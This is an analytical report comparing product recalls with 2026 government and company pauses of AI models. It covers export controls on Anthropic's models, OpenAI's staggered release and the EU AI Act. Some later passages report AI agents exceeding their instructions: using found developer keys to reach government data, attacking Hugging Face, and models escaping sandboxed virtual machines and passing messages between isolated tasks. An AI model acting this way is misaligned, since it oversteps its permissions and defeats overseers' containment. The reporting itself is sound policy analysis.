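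Samuels is right that a 6% correction rate does not mean 94% of the products are still hurting people. But the gap between 6% and 50% is too large to dismiss as a flaw in the measure, and it suggests that many owners don't hear about recalls. Price probably explains some of the gap, since companies are more likely to have contact details for buyers of expensive goods. In two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, the companies could contact the owners directly, and response rates were very high.

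An agency that accepts an inconvenient remedy to get a quick agreement may also end up with fewer products corrected. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) found that about half of the 323 CPSC recalls in 2023 offered only a repair or replacement. Some companies gave credit towards another purchase instead of a refund, or made customers register online and wait for instructions. Others paid $200 or more once customers sent a photograph of the disabled product.

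Recalled products that stay in homes can still kill people. Carol Cave, a CPSC compliance official, told the workshop that people had died after the announcement in three of the recalls her staff analysed. When the CPSC and Fisher-Price re-announced the Rock 'n Play recall in January 2023, they knew of at least eight babies who had died in the sleepers since the first announcement.

Williams (2018) noted in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* that very few companies seemed to have a marketing strategy for a recall. After the workshop, CPSC staff decided to prioritize direct notice and better marketing of recalls.

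### Recalled food still on the shelves

Food recalls can fail to remove products even from shops. In a December letter to the food industry, FDA (2025) described more than 4,000 checks of shops after a recall of infant formula linked to botulism. Officials found the formula still on sale at more than 175 locations in 36 states, or about 4% of the shops if each check covered a different one.

One shop was still selling the formula more than three weeks after the recall began. Another began discounting it five days after the manufacturer extended the recall to all its formula. Several reshelved cans that customers had returned. Some retailers hadn't heard about the recall, and others didn't know which lots it covered.

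The FDA found these failures because it checked for them, which it had not always done. According to the 2017 audit, the agency had planned to check half of the 126 businesses that had received Oasis's cheese but assigned checks at only two. It planned 160 checks for USPlabs and assigned 16. Inspectors found a supplement with an undeclared allergen still on sale at three shops about ten months after the company's recall notice.

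The CPSC's checks were also poorly targeted. GAO found that the agency made 15 checks for a recall of about 218,000 units with 115 reported injuries, but 20 for a less hazardous product with 1,807 units and two injuries. In January 2021, the CPSC issued new guidance that bases the number of checks on risk, the number of units, and the number of sellers.

### Would an order work better?

An order would not fix most of these problems, because the company still has to carry out the recall. Triangle missed its deadline and withheld its customer list even though it was under an order. A shop that hasn't heard of a voluntary recall may not hear of a mandatory one either, and an order gives someone with a $15 toy no more reason to return it. CPSC notes that the ban on selling recalled consumer products applies to both kinds of recall, which is why Peloton paid a penalty over 38 treadmills after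 a voluntary recall.

An order lets the FDA require progress reports, which it can only request in a voluntary recall. The FDA collected none in 11 of the 30 recalls the auditors studied, and in seven of those 11 the company had ignored its request. In the other 19, the first report arrived a median of 122 days after the recall began.

That advantage depends on the agency enforcing the requirement. Companies that settle with the CPSC typically agree to report every month, but GAO found that a quarter of them filed reports for fewer than half the required months. The CPSC began tracking missing reports across all its recalls in April 2022.

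There have been too few mandatory orders to tell whether they retrieve more products than negotiated recalls do. The FDA has issued one for food, covering kratom products, and has not published how much was returned. The CPSC's few cases involved companies that fought, often for years, while customers lost or threw away the products. A poor return rate after such a case might reflect the delay rather than the order. A fair comparison would need similar products with similar hazards, recalled at about the same stage of sale, some by agreement and others by order.

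Kasel and USPlabs both agreed to recalls within a week of a formal notice, while nSpired took more than five months without one. The auditors recommended that the FDA set time limits for raising a recall with a company and for starting a mandatory recall if the company refuses. They also wanted the agency to record when it first learned of each hazard, which would let it measure whether deadlines make recalls faster.

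## The US government's actions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government gave the AI developer Anthropic 90 minutes to take its two newest models out of service, according to a source at the company. A binding order arrived that afternoon. Congress has given no agency the power to recall an AI model, so officials used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Two weeks later, without issuing an order, officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new model.

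| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Receives the directive and disables both models | |
| 26 June | Gets clearance to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Learns that the controls are lifted | |
| 1 July | Restores public access to Fable 5 | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 widely |

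### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model, according to a summary by the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). A developer could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before it went to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials would choose together.

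Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations.

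Some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press noted that both the draft and the final order ruled that out by stating that nothing in them authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The order therefore gave nobody a new power to stop a release, but agencies kept the powers they already had, including export controls.

### From launch to shutdown

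Anthropic had released the first Mythos model in April to a small group of companies, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws in software for general release. By early June about 200 firms had access through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, which block requests on subjects such as cybersecurity.

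*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke directly to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

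Senior officials met the next morning, a Friday, and spent part of the day on the phone with Anthropic. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 pm. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the letter did not stop the company from training new ones.

### Whether officials asked first

Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they ordered anything, and accounts from both sides support this. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article based on anonymous officials, described a 24-hour effort to get the company to pull the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to removing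 the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a copy of the article headed *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic had much less than 24 hours to respond. A person close to the company told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon on Friday. The Anthropic source told Axios that the 90-minute demand came at 1 pm and that officials gave no details of the threat beyond calling it a matter of national security. By that account, the letter came a little over four hours after the demand. An official, however, told Axios that talks began early on Friday and went on for hours.

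The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic answered. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a senior White House official who called the directive "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. These accounts may describe the same calls, because officials who had set a 90-minute deadline would probably have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

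Anthropic had made a smaller withdrawal some weeks earlier, when officials asked it to cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos and it quickly did so. The White House says it threatened export controls over foreign access at about that time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking whether his department had first requested a voluntary pause, and whether it had shown Anthropic its evidence and given the company a chance to fix the problem (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The FDA must by law give a food company the chance to recall a product voluntarily before ordering a recall, but an export-control letter can take effect as soon as it arrives.

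### A licence requirement for foreigners

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. In his letter, he told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, the Miami Herald reported.

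Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use it to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

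The letter was broad partly because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto, unless that person was a permanent US resident. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. If it had left the models running, it would have risked penalties for every foreign user it failed to block. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built an identity check and kept serving Americans, but it had only an evening. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that a complete shutdown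 may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, though Anthropic would have struggled to comply any other way that night.

### Why lawyers questioned the order

The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer types a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on servers in the United States. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its rules, and companies have relied on them since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power.

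Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a foreign rival can copy much of a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write and read, but exclude the machine-readable version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the machine-readable version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make giving access to it a controlled release.

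A second objection concerns the regulation Lutnick cited, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence services in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought Mythos's capabilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether his department had followed that section's consultation and public-notice steps. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

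Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also thought it might conflict with court decisions that treat published computer code as protected speech. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, and strongest for a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

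Rozenshtein also considered whether a model's dangerous answer could count as controlled technology. The law covers information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But to ban all foreign access on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute.

The critics have the better argument on remote access, since they can cite the department's own past opinions. No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A settlement between the main parties left a doubtful power untested, as also happened when the CPSC tried to make Craig Zucker pay for the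 Buckyballs recall. Officials can threaten to use the power again, and a company that challenges it might win.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks were at an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, Herrera and Nolan reported, but by Thursday the two sides were working on a deal. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

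Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Investors would want to know whether it could sell its best products. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government risked damaging confidence in an industry it wanted to lead the world.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. The list had about 100 names, roughly half the number of firms that had used Mythos before the directive, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted for four more days, and Capacity reported on 29 June that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) had not yet approved its return.

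The 26 June letter contains only a vague promise from Anthropic in exchange. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved organisations.

DW reported that Lutnick, in a 30 June letter seen by Reuters, linked the end of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to cooperate with the government. He announced publicly that the controls in his first letter "are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

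Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It had trained an extra filter that blocked the method Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, although the filter also stopped more harmless coding requests. It then listed four commitments:

- It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
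- It would tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It would work with officials and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Officials seem to have gained something on the immediate problem and more on future models. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, they first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. They settled for a fix to one weakness. But the dispute, which was about two models, ended with promises about later ones, including early government access of the kind that Trump's order had left voluntary. Lars Noah's complaint about the FDA, that agencies use informal pressure to get what Congress never authorized them to demand, applies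 fairly well here.

Anthropic may have given up little with these concessions. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and in an essay that month Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. It is also unclear whether the deal required all four promises or Anthropic volunteered some of them.

The government continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after the controls ended. No licence was needed after 30 June, but Anthropic said that day it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

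### Security, misunderstanding or politics

Kessler told the House committee that the directive rested on the department's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A White House official also told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Any review must have been quick, because the letter went out the day after Amazon's warning.

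Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could match everything Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. The government had placed no controls on those models. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. That argument is about general abilities and does not show that Amazon's discovery was serious.

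Suspicion of China may explain more of the decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Suspicion of China would also fit the regulation Lutnick chose, which is about foreign military intelligence. However, Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the directive.

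Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the affair "a misunderstanding". The letter had given no details of the concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic also believed it had explicit approval to launch Fable 5. Confusion probably made the day worse, but by the evening each side knew roughly what the other thought. Officials disagreed with Amodei's view that the weakness was minor.

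Others suspected that the June directive was meant to put political pressure on Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. After the directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

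Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The restrictions on OpenAI later that month partly support his denial, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and still had to limit its release. But officials' remarks suggest that distrust of Anthropic mattered. One told Axios that people who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if the company couldn't make its safeguards perfect, a change of attitude might be enough.

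Most likely, officials were worried about Mythos-level models in general and also distrusted Anthropic. The worry would explain why they wanted some control over both companies' releases. The distrust would help explain why they gave Anthropic a legal order within hours, when a pause of a few days might have satisfied everyone.

### OpenAI's staggered release

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

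OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the plan on 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. He also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

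The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. It proposed names and the government gave feedback, the company told Roytburg and Nolan (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default", but thought a short delay was the best way to reach more customers soon.

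CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. It released all three models widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

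The White House objected to the words "green light". An official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. This is legally correct, because OpenAI was under no order and Trump's executive order forbids mandatory preclearance. But it describes the events poorly, because OpenAI had wanted a broad launch, the government asked it not to, and the company waited until officials were satisfied.

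Critics disliked the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Ball said licensing had existed informally since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Neither company could look up the standard its model had to meet, or appeal if the model failed.

### Did the Anthropic order influence OpenAI?

The timing suggests that the directive against Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which agreed to the limits less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products in an evening. Even a company that thought the directive unlawful would have had reason to agree, because a court case would take much longer than a preview of a couple of weeks. The day after the directive, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime and that companies "will not screw with the White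 House". Wingrove and Metz reported that the action against Anthropic had reverberated particularly at OpenAI.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's cooperation was not simply a reaction to the order against Anthropic. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic took its models down, and that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Limited previews were also already an accepted way to launch such models. Anthropic had chosen one for the first Mythos in April, when no directive existed.

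No public report describes officials threatening OpenAI with export controls, and Altman told staff only that cooperating was the quickest route to a wide release. OpenAI might have accepted some limits even without the Anthropic order. The order more plausibly affected how much OpenAI agreed to, since letting the government vet individual customers was a large concession for a company that said it disliked the arrangement.

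In July Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make another company come forward under the voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

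## Whether an AI pause would be negotiated in the same way

How closely a future pause would resemble a recall depends largely on what officials want the company to stop. In July, Kessler spoke of limiting the dissemination of models, by which he meant controlling who could use them. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had also held back the training of new models, although neither had reported that US officials ordered it to do so.

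### Withdrawing a model, delaying a release, halting training

The kind of AI pause closest to a recall is switching off a model that people already use, and it can work much better than a recall. Customers usually send their requests to servers that the developer controls or rents, so Anthropic could take two models offline worldwide within hours of the June directive. By contrast, a company that recalls household goods typically corrects only about 6% of the units in people's homes.

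That advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, strip out its safeguards and pass on copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and no order to DeepSeek could recall those copies. Officials could ask the websites that host the files to delete them, much as the CPSC turns to Amazon when it can't reach a seller. Downloaded copies would keep working, though, so officials have to act before such models are released.

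Delaying a release leaves nothing to retrieve, so it resembles a stop sale, or the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug, more than a recall. The developer can still use the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

A halt to training is even less like a recall. It is more like closing a factory, as the Justice Department asked a court to do to the maker of Darwin's pet food. Customers don't yet have the model being trained, so nobody outside the company may notice whether it has complied. The company's existing models stay on sale.

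### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The nearest thing to a recall power over AI models is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run chatbots. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a model's provider to meet its basic duties under the Act, such as documenting the model. The Commission can also ask for steps to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

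The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built on models. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same definitions apply to models, switching off a chatbot's model would count as a recall.

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A food company that refuses the FDA's request for a voluntary recall faces no fine for the refusal itself.

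Article 93 also provides for bargaining. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, whereas the FDA must give a food company the chance to recall a product voluntarily before ordering a recall. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

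These commitments have more legal force than a recall agreement with the CPSC, whose corrective action plans don't bind the company. The European Commission already settles many competition cases this way. The company can avoid a finding against it, and the regulator gets terms it can enforce.

The Act also gives providers procedural rights taken from the EU's general rules on unsafe products. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. It can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

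Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a request under Article 93 in its first four months of enforcement. That is weak evidence about private talks, because the Commission doesn't have to announce a dialogue under Article 93.

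The main gap in the Commission's powers concerns training. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lists measures that restrict a model's supply, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission might argue that pausing further training counts as a step to reduce risk, but no case has tested that reading. A US developer could also respond to a request by leaving the European market and changing nothing elsewhere.

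### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first halted development in July 2026, after a cyberattack by its AI on the start-up Hugging Face became public. In August it explained its slower pace in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety policy. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at about the same time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

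The second halt came on Friday 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training hours after disclosing that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites. In one case the agents found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

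A later account, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), attributes OpenAI's training delay to a different event, in which an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Both events may have contributed, but the repairs fit Lotz's account better.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described those repairs on 23 October. The company had built offline environments for training and testing, then had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine the software running on them. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI announced the same day that it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes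 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The pause had lasted four weeks. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when it had met that condition. Raw Farm likewise declared its own cheese recall over after ten days in 2024. OpenAI used this discretion far more responsibly, but both companies decided when to stop and when to start again.

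### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 November Anthropic announced limits on training, release and internal use. Lotz reported that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and limited its own employees' use of one.

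Press reports partly conflated these decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. Six weeks from 30 November is 11 January, which matches the training delay in Lotz's article, so the six weeks may refer to either decision or both.

Amodei gave different reasons for the limits on use. He wrote that the company's filters against misuse weren't good enough for more capable models, and that staff needed time to strengthen monitoring before using one model fully in-house. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay to training, and that the delay could last longer if progress on safety disappointed him.

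Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people can't check the results in time. Two weeks is short, and Amodei presented the wait as a small first step.

### Was there a legal threat?

In June, the government had pushed both companies into accepting limits by sending Anthropic an export-control directive and OpenAI a request. Neither company described a comparable demand in the autumn. An export-control letter would also have been a poor tool for securing a pause, since the June directive had left Anthropic free to keep training new models.

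The White House was not threatening to order companies to stop training either. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

The laboratories did face political pressure, though. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing them to slow down, and OpenAI announced its September pause on the day it had to explain what its agents had done on government websites. Johnson described the November midterm elections as partly a backlash against AI. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already called AI regulation a priority for a new majority. Anthropic made its announcement less than a month after the vote, along with a proposal for the law Congress should write.

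These pauses therefore look more like recalls that companies start themselves than like Kasel's recall, which followed a formal notice. Fear of future law may have played some part, as it does in economic models of voluntary pollution agreements. But the companies had strong reasons of their own to stop, since a model that breaks out of its test environment can harm its developer as well as other people.

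### What Amodei asked for and how OpenAI replied

Amodei's request for legal limits had grown over six months. In June he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The same day, Anthropic published a framework that would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Quartz, 2026). It would also let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Two days later, the government took down two of Anthropic's models without any such law.

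In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond releases and argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

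For that last principle, he considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block training and deployment until the matching safeguards exist. He told readers he was more enthusiastic about pauses in training, Johnson reported, because a company that wants to resume has a reason to build safer technology. New legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. The centre appears to be a renamed CAISI, which tested models in June.

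The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Amodei seems to mean that the whole field should not stop, while a particular company should sometimes have to wait before its next step. Recall law treats food similarly, since the FDA can halt sales of one company's cheese without shutting down the rest of the industry.

OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for continued work on smarter AI but also for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the essay's two main principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before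 passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by "perplexity", which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Downes called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism fits the first principle, since a limit that keeps moving restrains a company only if someone outside the company controls it. The second principle is more promising because it would make the developer prove that its safeguards work before continuing, whereas a recall law usually makes the agency prove that the product is dangerous.

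Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That description fits his critics better than his competitors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, predates the autumn pauses. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the first federal bill that would let someone turn off a frontier model.

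Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary would first have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than about 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

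Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. The fine for a single violation lasting 90 days could reach $900 million. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by investors before June, so the criminal penalty might worry executives more than the fine.

The bill is weaker on detecting danger in time. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control over a model, whether or not it caused harm. But Commerce would have no power to demand documents or testimony, and Congress would provide no money for the office running the system. Only the outside bodies that check roughly the five largest developers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, who would not be required to act.

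In October, a confidential draft bill from Anthropic leaked to Politico. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the draft set almost the same threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that it would also in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic, which lost two models to a Commerce order in June, was willing to leave that power with Commerce provided the law set a high threshold.

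Sanders wants something much stricter. The bill he unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

None of these proposals appears to have become law. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. For now, the federal arrangement is still the voluntary testing programme under Trump's June executive order. State laws focus on what companies must disclose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that whistleblower protection and incident reporting were common, though reporting deadlines varied.

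### Evidence before anyone is hurt

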